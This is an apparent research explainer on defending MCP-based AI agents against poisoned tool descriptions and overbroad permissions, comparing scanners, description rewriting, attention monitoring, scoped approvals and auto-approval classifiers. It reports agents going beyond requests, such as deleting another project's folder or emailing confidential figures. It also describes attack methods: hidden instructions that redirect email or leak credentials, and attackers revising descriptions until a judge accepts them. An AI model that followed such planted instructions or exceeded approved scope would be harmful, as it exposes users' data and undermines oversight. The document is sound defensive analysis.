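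Pinning only detects changes from the version the user first approved, so it doesn't help if that version was already malicious. If the weather tool's description had included the calendar instruction on the first day, the hash would match at every later check and the client would never ask for approval again. Removing the instruction, however, would trigger a new prompt.

A signature doesn't solve this either, because it proves who wrote a text but not that the text is harmless. An attacker can validly sign a poisoned description with their own key. A signature does make it harder for the author to deny responsibility, and an identity service can withdraw its approval after someone discovers the harm. But if an honest developer sells a popular tool along with its signing key, the new owner's first malicious update will also have a valid signature.

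Renewed consent can be only as informed as the original approval. If the client showed the user only the title "Weather", it pinned a description that the user may never have read. A person or a content scanner has to examine the description itself to catch harmful text at the original approval.

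## Can tool descriptions be checked before the model reads them?

A client can check a tool description at discovery, before the model reads it, but few clients do. Huang and colleagues found no automatic check of descriptions in five of the seven clients they tested. The available checks can stop crude tool poisoning, but they miss many subtler attacks and flag some harmless descriptions.

| Method | What it reads | What it decides | What happens next |
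|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The description, and sometimes the input schema | Whether the text matches a list of suspicious forms | The client rejects the tool or warns the user |
| A classifier or language model | The description | Whether the text seems malicious | The client rejects the tool or warns the user |
| Comparison with the code | The description and the source code | Whether the tool does what the description claims | A client or registry blocks the tool or labels it |
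| Replacement | The source code, plus test runs | What an accurate description would be | The model gets the new text, and nobody asks the user |
| Registry review | Whatever the registry collects about the tool | Whether to list the tool | The registry refuses the tool, or lists it with a label |

### Pattern rules

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It needs no language model and adds hardly any delay. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten servers, including GitHub's.

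| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Honest descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The instruction check alone would have rejected the same 20 scenarios, with six false alarms instead of nine.

In some of the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, the instruction was outside the description, for example in a tool's result. In others it was in the description, but phrased as a policy, written in another language or built around a file path. The scanner missed some examples of the two kinds of attack that had worked best on the models, non-English instructions and attacks on a call's arguments, so the 44.4% may overstate how much harm the scanner would prevent.

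A ready-made scanner did worse. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested the pattern rules in Cisco's mcp-scanner on 1,907 agent sessions, some of which used a tampered server. The rules flagged 15.9% of the attacks and 16.3% of the harmless sessions, so an alert was no evidence of an attack. The test put the scanner at a disadvantage because some attackers had changed only the server's code, which no check of descriptions can detect, and the researchers had left the scanner's optional language model switched off.

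### How many alerts would be correct?

Even a scanner that beats chance can produce mostly false alarms if malicious descriptions are rare. Suppose a client scans 1,000 descriptions, of which 5% are malicious, and Shaikh and Montaruli's rates apply:

- Of the 50 malicious descriptions, the scanner flags 44.4%, or about 22.
- Of the 950 honest ones, it flags 7.2%, or about 68.
- That makes about 90 alerts, of which 22, or roughly one in four, are correct.

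This figure is only illustrative because the 44.4% is a share of scenarios, while the 7.2% is a share of individual descriptions. A scenario counts as rejected if the scanner flags any description in it.

The 5% is also an assumption, and is probably far too high for the official registry, where a scan of over 14,000 servers found no poisoned definitions. If one description in 1,000 were malicious, only about one alert in 160 would be correct at the same rates.

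A user with 150 tools would get about 11 false alerts. If the client rejected every flagged tool, the user would lose about 11 working tools. If it asked the user about each one instead, it would add to approval fatigue.

### Why subtle instructions resemble honest guidance

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that merely named another tool on the same server. One advised the model to use a different file-reading tool. This is useful advice, but an attacker who wants to redirect an agent to another tool would write much the same sentence.

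A scanner could flag a tool description only when it refers to another server's tools, which would probably remove those six false alarms. But an attacker could then give one of their own tools the same name as a trusted one, so that a reference to the trusted tool would look like a reference to their own.

Praise in a tool description is even harder to judge than commands. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Context7 and Exa, two real servers that look up programming documentation. Exa's developer promised "highest quality" results in the description and strongly encouraged the model to use the tool for any coding task. The model might then choose Exa even when the user had asked for Context7. The paper classifies this as tool poisoning, though the developer may just have been advertising. A scanner that reads only the description can't tell whether the results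 are the best.

*MCPTox* suggests removing suspicious commands from a description instead of rejecting the tool. This would keep more tools available, but it has the same two weaknesses as telling the model to ignore commands. Legitimate tools need some commands in their descriptions, and false statements of fact would remain.

### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise a disguised instruction that no fixed pattern matches. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes a three-stage scanner in which pattern rules block obvious attacks, a trained classifier looks for subtler ones, and a language model decides the uncertain cases. This is a sensible way to limit cost and false alarms.

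A judge that reads only descriptions can easily confuse a powerful tool with a malicious one. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), this confusion caused false alarms in Cisco's scanner when its language model was switched on. A tool that runs any command on the user's computer is dangerous, and a client may well want to restrict it, but its description can be honest.

Attackers can also test tool descriptions before publishing them. Li and colleagues' automated attack already screened its own drafts for signs of malice, and an attacker who knows which judge a popular client uses could keep revising a description until that judge accepts it.

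### Comparing the description with the code

A tool's description can be checked against its source code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* presents DCIChecker, which collects each tool's code, including the helper functions it calls, and uses a language model to compare that code with the description.

The model tends to favour whichever answer the question suggests. When the researchers asked only whether the description and code were consistent, it found 47% of the real mismatches. When they asked only whether the two were inconsistent, it found every real mismatch, but 21% of the mismatches it reported were false. DCIChecker therefore prompts the model with both questions and, if the answers differ, has it weigh the two arguments.

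On 400 tools that people had checked, 96% of DCIChecker's alarms were correct, and it found 97.5% of the mismatches. The second figure is probably too high, because DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 but only about one in nine of all the tools it could compare. If the error rates for flagged and unflagged tools were the same across the full dataset, it would find about 83% of mismatches.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%), and 35% of servers had at least one. The most common problem was a description that promised features the code lacked. Other mismatches matter more for consent:

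- One description promised that the user would have to confirm an order before it went to a trading exchange. The code submitted the order immediately.
- Another tool supposedly converted PDF files on the user's own computer. It actually uploaded them to an outside service.

A user could read either description in full, understand every word and still not give informed consent, because the description was false.

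A description can match its tool's code and still be poisoned. For example, a weather tool's description might include an instruction to check the user's calendar before each lookup, while the code looks up the weather as described. A checker that only looks for false claims about the code could miss this instruction because it concerns the agent's behaviour. A client would need to check for both false claims and malicious instructions.

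Existing scanners detect few mismatches. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches, Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21. Cisco's scanner has an option to compare code with descriptions. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) tested this option on 100 servers and got two reports, both false alarms.

### Replacing the server's description

Instead of judging the developer's description, a client could discard it and write a new one from the code. Ye and colleagues' system, TRUSTDESC, does this in three stages:

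1. It finds the code that runs when an agent calls the tool and removes parts that the tool can never reach. Otherwise the new description might promise features that exist somewhere in the server but not in this tool.
2. It deletes the developer's comments, shortens long names in the code and removes promotional words from them, since an attacker could hide claims there. A language model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema.
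3. It turns the claims in the new description into small tasks, has an agent try them and deletes any claim that proves false.

The last stage caught a model's false claim that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error in the test, so TRUSTDESC replaced the claim with an instruction to include the sign.

Developers' descriptions often contain guidance that took effort to get right, so replacing them could make agents perform worse. Ye and colleagues tested this with 208 tasks for 52 tools from 12 servers. The agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. Running costs rose by 0.3%, and tasks finished 1.7% faster. With the cheapest commercial model, writing a description cost 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

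The gain of seven or eight tasks is small, so it is safer to conclude only that rewriting need not hurt performance. The originals were not hard to improve on, since Ye and colleagues considered only 16 of the 52 complete and detailed. A company that has carefully tuned its descriptions might lose more from rewriting, because code rarely explains when to prefer one tool over another or why a team works in a certain order. Each task also centred on one tool, so the results provide little evidence about long jobs where such guidance matters most.

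In tests against tool poisoning, TRUSTDESC removed the malicious or misleading wording from all seven published examples that Ye and colleagues tried. They also had a model rename functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool sound better than an equivalent rival. The agent picked the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and the rate showed no upward trend. The lack of a trend is encouraging, but an attacker would publish the most successful version, so the 67.4% matters more, even if it was partly luck.

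TRUSTDESC needs the source code and assumes that the code isn't malicious. Ye and colleagues leave malicious code to malware scanners and exclude remote servers whose code nobody can inspect. Eight of the 20 servers they first drew at random were remote or needed a paid account, so they dropped them. The system doesn't prompt the user, but it could make approval more meaningful if the client showed the user the same new description it gave the model.

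### Finding risks without the code

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues counted 18,770 active servers in the official registry and found that 16% had neither a public code repository nor a downloadable package, which left no code to examine. Their program, MCPSEC, uses only tool names, descriptions and schemas.

MCPSEC covers a different danger from tool poisoning. It assumes that the server is not malicious and checks whether an outsider could put instructions into a tool's results, for example by commenting on a coding project. A language model works out where each tool's data probably comes from, then rates whether the text reaches the agent intact, how easily an outsider could plant it, whether the output has room for instructions, and whether the server filters it. For each risky tool, MCPSEC describes a possible attack that a person can test later.

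The researchers tried MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular servers. They confirmed with test attacks that 95 of the tools were vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. But it flagged 143 tools in all, or 81% of the sample, and flagging every tool would have found all 95. A simpler agent flagged 98 tools and found 81 of the vulnerable ones.

The other 82 tools may not all be safe, because some could not be tested ethically or in practice, so the study gives no true false-alarm rate. As the best substitute, people who read the flagged tools' source code judged the predicted attack implausible for 24.5% of them, mostly because the tool returned only something like a status code or a count.

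A warning on four tools out of five would be useless to a user, but a client could still use MCPSEC's results in the background. MCP's risk labels don't reliably identify tools that return strangers' text. MCPSEC could identify them for honest servers, and the client could then be more careful after the agent has used one. This wouldn't work for a malicious server, because MCPSEC's predictions depend on the description being true.

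### Review by a registry

A registry can check a tool once for everyone, so it can use slower methods. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* recommends that registries refuse tools with clear mismatches or undisclosed side effects, require evidence of accuracy for high-impact tools, and show users whether a tool has passed. Refusing a tool protects users without requiring a decision from them, but if the registry only labels it, they must still decide whether to use it.

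A registry can also handle false alarms far better than a user can. One recent collection from the official registry contained about 98,000 tools. If a pattern scanner flagged 7.2% of them, reviewers would have about 7,000 descriptions to read. At five minutes each, that is about 15 weeks' work for one person, which is feasible for an organisation. Reviewers can also ask the developer about a suspicious description, for example why a weather tool needs to mention email.

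The official registry's records don't include tool definitions, so it would first have to collect them, and clients would need to pin the reviewed version. For the 16% of servers with no public code or package, a reviewer could examine only the description and the results of test calls.

### Checking the model's attention

Another approach is to let the model read the description and then check whether the description has improperly influenced a tool call. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier pieces of text as it produces the next one. It examines these weights after the model has written a call but before the tool runs, so it can stop the call but can't keep a bad description out of the model's context.

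If a user asks for an email, the call should depend mostly on the user's request and the email tool's description. A weather tool's description should hardly matter. MindGuard therefore calculates this ratio for every tool that the model did not call:

`ratio = influence of the uncalled tool / (influence of the request + influence of the called tool)`

To measure influence, MindGuard ignores words that attract attention whatever the task, then adds up the squares of the remaining attention weights. Suppose the weather description has an influence of 0.6, the request 0.3 and the email tool 0.2. The ratio is 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.2. With a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard would flag the call and name the weather tool as the source. It calculates separate ratios for the choice of tool and for the arguments, so it can also detect a changed recipient.

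The threshold determines the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-8b:

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms with a poisoned description present | False alarms with only clean descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

These rates are much better than any description scanner achieved, although the detection figures for this model are based on only 68 successful attacks. Across five models, some of which the researchers also ran in a reasoning mode, MindGuard identified the right tool in at least 95.5% of the attacks it caught. It added less than a second to each call.

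Ordinary client developers mostly can't use this method because it needs the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to their models don't reveal. Wang and colleagues intend it for those companies and for people who run open models themselves. They tested only fairly small open models, so its accuracy on the strongest current ones is unknown. They argue that an attacker would struggle to steer a model without attracting its attention, but they did not test attacks designed to do so.

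MindGuard also excludes calls to the poisoned tool itself, so it would not cover Invariant Labs' first attack, in which the agent put stolen credentials into the malicious tool's own parameter. It might also flag legitimate guidance. If one tool's description includes an instruction to sign in before fetching data, that description should influence the call to the sign-in tool.

### How to show a scan result to a user

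People would soon dismiss a warning such as "This description may be unsafe" without reading it, as they do with some other prompts. The warning would be wrong most of the time, and it gives the user no way to judge whether the scanner is right.

A better warning would quote the suspicious sentence and explain what it could affect. For the weather tool, it might read, "This weather tool includes instructions about sending email. Should it be able to influence your email?" The user doesn't need to understand prompt injection to answer that. Ordinary approval prompts also don't show what influenced a call. If the client can trace a call to its source, as MindGuard does, it could include that information when asking for approval: "The weather tool seems to have influenced this email's recipient. Do you want to send it to this address?"

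The client should also make it safe to ignore the warning. It could withhold the suspicious sentence, or the whole tool, until the user explicitly accepts it. A user who closes the window would then temporarily lose a feature instead of exposing their mail. If the text almost never has a legitimate purpose, as with instructions hidden in invisible characters, the client can reject the tool without asking and log the reason.

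For a new server, the client could show all the flagged tools on one screen, which would interrupt the user less than a separate warning for each. It could then remember the user's answer until the tool descriptions change. If users accept nearly every flagged sentence, the developer should examine a sample of them, because the scanner may be flagging too much harmless text or users may have stopped reading the warnings.

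A green "Scanned" badge on tools that pass would suggest that their descriptions are safe, but Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner let 25 of 45 attack scenarios through. The client could list its checks on a details page and leave the badge off the approval screen, where people might take it as a reason not to read the description.

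## Can narrower permissions limit the harm from a misled agent?

Narrower permissions can limit the harm when a misled agent attempts a call that goes beyond what the user approved. They can't help if the agent does harm within the approved limits or without calling a tool. Clients need some protection of this kind because scanners miss many poisoned tool descriptions.

### Why "Always allow this tool" covers too much

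Standing permissions for MCP tools usually apply regardless of a call's arguments, so a user who clicks "Always allow" when an agent searches a sales folder also lets it search their tax records.

*Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a program that checks calls between the client and its tool servers and replaces broad permissions with narrower ones. According to the paper, limiting a permission to one project still leaves it too broad. In Claude Code, that limit only determines when the permission applies, so an approved search tool can still look anywhere on the computer while the user is working on that project. If one tool can both list and delete files, a single permission covers both actions.

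OAuth scopes don't restrict an agent to the user's specific task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope permits a type of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, and doesn't depend on task details such as the amount or the payee. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found a similar weakness. By default, these frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't authorize each call.

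Broad permissions are also common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

### How ConLeash describes and compares calls

ConLeash intercepts each call before it reaches the server and describes it by four properties:

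| Property | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Input scope | Where the data comes from | One exact file, its folder, anywhere on the computer, the agent's context, the internal network, the internet |
| Output destination | Where the data goes | The same locations |
| Sensitivity | Whether the data is sensitive | Not sensitive, sensitive |
| Effects | What the call does | Any combination of read, write, delete, run code and start a process |

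A language model assigns these values after reading the tool's specification and the call's arguments. Ordinary software then applies the rules to the values, so the same values and rules always produce the same decision.

To compare a call with an earlier approval, ConLeash uses an ordering from narrow to broad. The symbol ⊑ means "is the same as, or narrower than":

`exact file ⊑ its folder ⊑ anywhere on the computer`

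`internal network ⊑ internet`

`{read} ⊑ {read, write}`

Approval for data that isn't sensitive doesn't cover sensitive data. The agent's context is separate from the other locations, so permission to show the model a file doesn't include permission to send the file to a website. A call falls within an approval only if all four of its properties do:

`call ⊑ approval` if and only if

`input ⊑ approved input, output ⊑ approved output, sensitivity ⊑ approved sensitivity, and effects ⊑ approved effects`

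A call that is broader in any respect needs a new decision. The network ordering is debatable because it treats permission to contact the internet as permission to also contact internal machines. A user who lets an agent post to a public website may not want it to contact the company's payroll server.

For each call, ConLeash does the following:

1. It denies the call if it breaks one of the user's fixed rules. Users write these in ordinary language, for example "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A model translates them into formal rules, and ConLeash checks the translation against test cases. No later approval can override a fixed rule.
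2. It allows the call if it falls within an earlier approval.
3. Otherwise it asks the user, offering scopes of different breadth. For a file, the choices might be that file, its folder or a larger folder. The user's choice becomes a new approval that covers later calls.

It also asks if the most specific rules that apply to a call disagree.

### A file search that leaves its folder

In an example from *Options, Not Clicks*, a user asks an agent to reply to a product inquiry. The user has set the fixed rule about files outside `/project/`. The agent then asks to search for prices in `/project/sales/`, and the user allows searches of that folder. ConLeash stores an approval like this:

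`⟨folder, agent's context, not sensitive, {read}⟩, limited to /project/sales/*`

If the agent next reads a price list in that folder, ConLeash describes the call as:

`⟨exact file, agent's context, not sensitive, {read}⟩`

An exact file is narrower than a folder and the other three values match, so the call runs without a prompt. Later, the agent tries to search `/home/`, which contains the user's personal files:

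`⟨anywhere on the computer, agent's context, not sensitive, {read}⟩`

This search covers more than the approved folder, so ConLeash prompts the user for permission. "Always allow" would have let the search run because the tool is the same.

If the user allows the search, the agent might find a sensitive file, compress it and try to email the archive. ConLeash carries the "sensitive" label from the file to the archive and detects that sensitive data is about to leave the computer. The fixed rule blocks the email without asking the user, even if the user has already approved the email tool.

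The stored path matters as much as the four properties, because searches of `/project/secrets/` and `/project/sales/` could have the same four values and differ only in path. An email approval can likewise specify the permitted recipients and the folder that attachments may come from.

ConLeash treats the output of any program the agent runs as sensitive, because it can't determine what the program did. This is cautious, but it could cause unnecessary prompts for developers, whose agents run programs all the time.

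### How accurately does it find calls that go too far?

The researchers built a benchmark of 984 traces (recorded sequences of tool calls) for 13 real MCP servers. ConLeash made the correct decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 calls. It found every call that exceeded an earlier approval, and blocked 341 of the 356 that broke a fixed rule. Some of the rules it failed to enforce depend on distinctions it can't express, such as whether a calendar guest's email address belongs to an outside organisation.

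ConLeash got every call right in 96.1% of the traces where an agent used one server, but in only 82.6% of those where it used several. The model sometimes gave similar calls different labels, which led to unnecessary prompts.

These figures measure how well ConLeash applies its own definitions. A language model generated the traces, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating the same approval procedure that ConLeash uses. The 98.2% therefore doesn't show how often users would agree that a call deserved a prompt.

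The researchers also collected 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which crossed a boundary as ConLeash defines it. They replayed the sessions with different approval methods:

| Approval method | Boundary crossings found, of 291 |
|---|---|
| ConLeash | 278 (95.5%) |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 (2.1%) |
| "Always allow" for a tool or a whole server | 0 |

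About one call in five crossed a boundary. Most of these calls were probably ordinary steps in a developer's work, though the paper doesn't report how many were harmful. Catching 278 of the boundary-crossing calls would take about six prompts per session, compared with 29 if the client asked about every call. This is a useful reduction, but six prompts could still tire someone who runs several sessions a day.

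Speed is a more immediate problem. The model takes 4.69 seconds to analyse each call, while the rule check takes 8.2 milliseconds. A session of 29 calls would take more than two minutes longer. The researchers expect stored results to remove most of the delay, but they did not measure this. Stored results should help most with repeated calls, while a new path or recipient may need a new analysis, and those arguments most need checking.

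### Why auto mode found so few crossings

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode as a safer option for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks entirely. Its classifier judges each action against the user's request. Auto mode wasn't built to find boundary crossings, and the classifier doesn't keep a record of which folders and recipients the user has approved.

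In one of the real sessions, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as a local file operation, but ConLeash flagged it because the user's approval covered only the first project. The prompt could have prevented a mistaken deletion if the agent had confused the two projects, but it would have been unnecessary if the user had wanted both folders cleaned up.

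Auto mode blocked only seven calls in all 50 sessions. One was blocked by mistake, and the other six were crossings that involved obviously dangerous commands, such as one that forcibly stops running programs. The comparison shows that auto mode can't replace a record of what the user approved, but not that it missed 285 dangerous actions.

### What people did with narrower choices

In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, sixteen people tried both ConLeash and an ordinary approval dialog. Each supervised six prepared tasks, three with each design. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond the request, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

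Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. More standing permissions normally mean less protection, but these had limits, and a call outside them triggered another prompt. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the calls, which ran without a prompt.

Participants also wrote fixed rules for three further tasks with a live agent. ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of these 48 rules. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. People naturally give assistants instructions like this, so a finished product would need to ask what the user meant.

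Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. Their median confidence that later actions would stay within what they had intended was 5 out of 5 for ConLeash and 3 for the ordinary dialog. When the researchers described a case in which auto mode would allow an action and ConLeash would ask for permission, all 16 trusted ConLeash.

The study is small, and a researcher supervised each session by video call, which may have made participants more attentive or more polite. The paper also doesn't report how many of the excessive calls people refused with each design. This omission matters because Yan's participants blocked less overreach when they had set rules in advance, even though they felt just as much in control. In ConLeash, unlike in Yan's design, people mostly set the limits while looking at a real call. This may help them choose better limits, but they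 could still approve the next prompt without thinking.

### Which effects of a poisoned description could ConLeash stop?

*Options, Not Clicks* excludes malicious servers from the threats ConLeash is meant to handle. It assumes that servers may have faults or excessive powers but are generally honest. The tests therefore don't measure protection against tool poisoning, though the design suggests what would happen in such an attack.

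| What the poisoned description makes the agent do | Could ConLeash stop it? |
|---|---|
| Open a private key outside the approved folder | Yes, by asking the user or applying a fixed rule |
| Send an email to the attacker instead of a colleague | Yes, if the approval names the permitted recipients. No, if it covers any outside address |
| Put private messages in the weather tool's location field | Only if it labels the messages as sensitive or recognises that the data is going to an outside server |
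| Write a security flaw into a file in the approved folder | No, because the agent may write there |
| Choose the attacker's tool over a better one | No. It might ask about the first call, but the prompt would not mention the better tool |
| Leave a warning out of an answer | No, because there is no call to check |

ConLeash would be most useful against shadowing, such as the redirected email in Invariant Labs' second experiment. If the user had approved emails only to colleagues, the redirected email would have triggered a prompt showing the attacker's address. The user would still have had to notice the address and refuse.

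The weather tool is harder because, as with Yan's classifier, the labels depend on text that the attacker wrote. If the attacker falsely described the tool as running entirely on the user's computer, the model might record the destination as local. The rule check would then apply the user's rules correctly, but to a false label. A client could reduce this risk by treating every third-party server as an outside destination, regardless of its description, but this would cause more prompts for tools that do run locally.

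Even correct labels don't prevent all harm. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of controls on individual calls, found that these controls can't inspect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. For example, an agent allowed to email a user's accountant could include medical details in an otherwise normal message. The benchmark also found that strict limits can block legitimate variations in a call.

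### Who else could write the rules?

ConLeash builds its rules from the user's choices, while Progent, AgentBound and MiniScope get theirs from other sources. The source affects how much work the user has to do and how well the rules protect against a malicious server.

| System | Who or what supplies the rules | What the software limits | What the user may have to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, from the user's task | Tools and their arguments | Rules that would allow more than before |
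| AgentBound | The server's developer, with help from a model that reads the code | The files, network addresses and settings that the server's program can reach | Particular folders and addresses |
| MiniScope | The OAuth scopes of the connected service | Groups of functions, such as reading email | Each new group |

In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues have a model write rules for each task. If the user asks the agent to send a summary to their own Slack account, the rules might allow Slack messages only to that account. The model can revise the rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Narrower rules take effect automatically, and broader ones need approval.

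Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hostile instructions. The test approved every broader rule automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so the extra work would be modest.

Tool poisoning would be harder for this design to handle, because the model that writes the first rules also receives the list of available tools. A poisoned description could therefore influence those rules from the start, and the solver couldn't detect this because it would have no earlier rules to compare them with. On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent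 can't stop an attacker from making an agent favour one valid product over another, or from changing only the agent's written answer.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts what a server can access, without relying on the model's judgement once the server is running. Each server comes with a list of the abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves specific folders and addresses, and the server runs in a container, a closed-off environment that blocks everything else. This also limits malicious code. For example, a fake Google Maps server that tried to contact an unapproved address could not reach it.

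Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on ten deliberately vulnerable servers from a public collection. It stopped both tool poisoning attacks and the rug pull, all of which depended on access to files or other system resources. But in a separate test, it could not stop a time server whose description redirected cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. The transfers went through a permitted service, and only the recipient was wrong. ConLeash or Progent could limit the recipient. A container on the user's computer also can't restrict a program running on a remote server.

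Developers would have to supply accurate lists of abilities. Bühler and colleagues used a model to generate lists and sent them to the developers of 96 servers. They report 80.9% accuracy based on 17 acceptances and four rejections, but most developers did not reply. A malicious developer could also request more access than the server needs, so the user would still have to judge the request.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) groups a service's functions into broader categories, based on its OAuth scopes, to reduce the number of decisions. A solver then finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. If an agent that may only read email plans to delete a message, it needs a new permission, which the user can refuse. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user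 was.

The same method showed that some existing products request more access than they use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 functions, although permissions covering 32 would have been enough for its advertised actions. Narrower permissions would reduce the possible damage without asking users anything extra.

But MiniScope doesn't check arguments within a permission. An agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone, so MiniScope would not stop the redirected message in Invariant Labs' experiment. Zhu and colleagues chose this limit because approving every recipient could overwhelm users, and they suggest finer checks as an optional addition. Leaving arguments unchecked seems a reasonable compromise for reading a calendar, but a poor one for sending money or private files.

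*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging these systems not only by the attacks they block, but also by how often they refuse legitimate calls, how much work they create for users and how much delay they add. The published results can't be ranked directly because each system was tested against different attacks and relied on different assumptions about the server.

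### How well does automatic approval work?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published evidence on letting a model approve actions. Both companies sell the products they tested, but some of Anthropic's evidence comes from outside testers.

In Anthropic's largest experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. At one point in each session, the testing company replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

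This is strong evidence that auto mode is better than inattentive clicking, but weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, because the testers used a practice environment in which they had little to lose. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Users may reject some plans for being bad rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people still make real decisions when the question is worth their time.

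Auto mode does worse on actions where the danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond a request, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorize overwriting the project's history. An explicit record of approved scopes, like ConLeash's, could help because the classifier would have less to infer.

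Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

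Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The result is better evidence that the models themselves resist prompt injection than that the classifier stops it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

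Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which Codex works freely inside a sandbox and a separate agent reviews its requests to go outside it. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests. These figures measure how much interruption the system removes, but not how many harmful requests it catches. OpenAI's documentation warns that the review is not a guarantee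 and covers only requests to cross a boundary. It advises users to allow narrow commands, such as running a project's tests, instead of every command that starts with `python`.

Automatic approval and narrower permissions can also work together. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll company Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that restricts what agents can do before auto mode makes a decision. One of its engineers still checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Combining the two also makes sense for tool poisoning, because fixed limits can block a forbidden recipient whatever auto mode's classifier decides, and the classifier may catch a dangerous call that the limits permit. No published test seems to have measured how much the combination helps when tool descriptions are malicious.

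## Who should be responsible for asking and checking?

The client's developer should do most of the asking and checking, because the client has the server's text, the user's request and a screen where it can ask the user. An employer can take over some of this work for its staff. But few rules require anyone to do it, and the makers of several widely used components have said that this work isn't their job.

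### Five reports and five rejections

Before publishing their results, Shaikh and Montaruli privately reported five problems to four organisations. One was the group that maintains MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The other three make frameworks for building agents. The four organisations rejected all five reports.

| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for the rejection |
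|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK maintainers | A server can change a tool after approval | The host protects users by reviewing tool calls, and an attacker would control any change notice |
| LangChain | The library doesn't check the authenticity of what servers send | The library should pass the information on exactly as it arrives |
| LangChain | A function skips the check of a call's arguments against the tool's schema | The function works as intended |
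| Microsoft, for its framework AutoGen | A server can change a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its framework Haystack | Tool poisoning | This is how a trusted configuration behaves, and users should vet outside servers like any other outside service |

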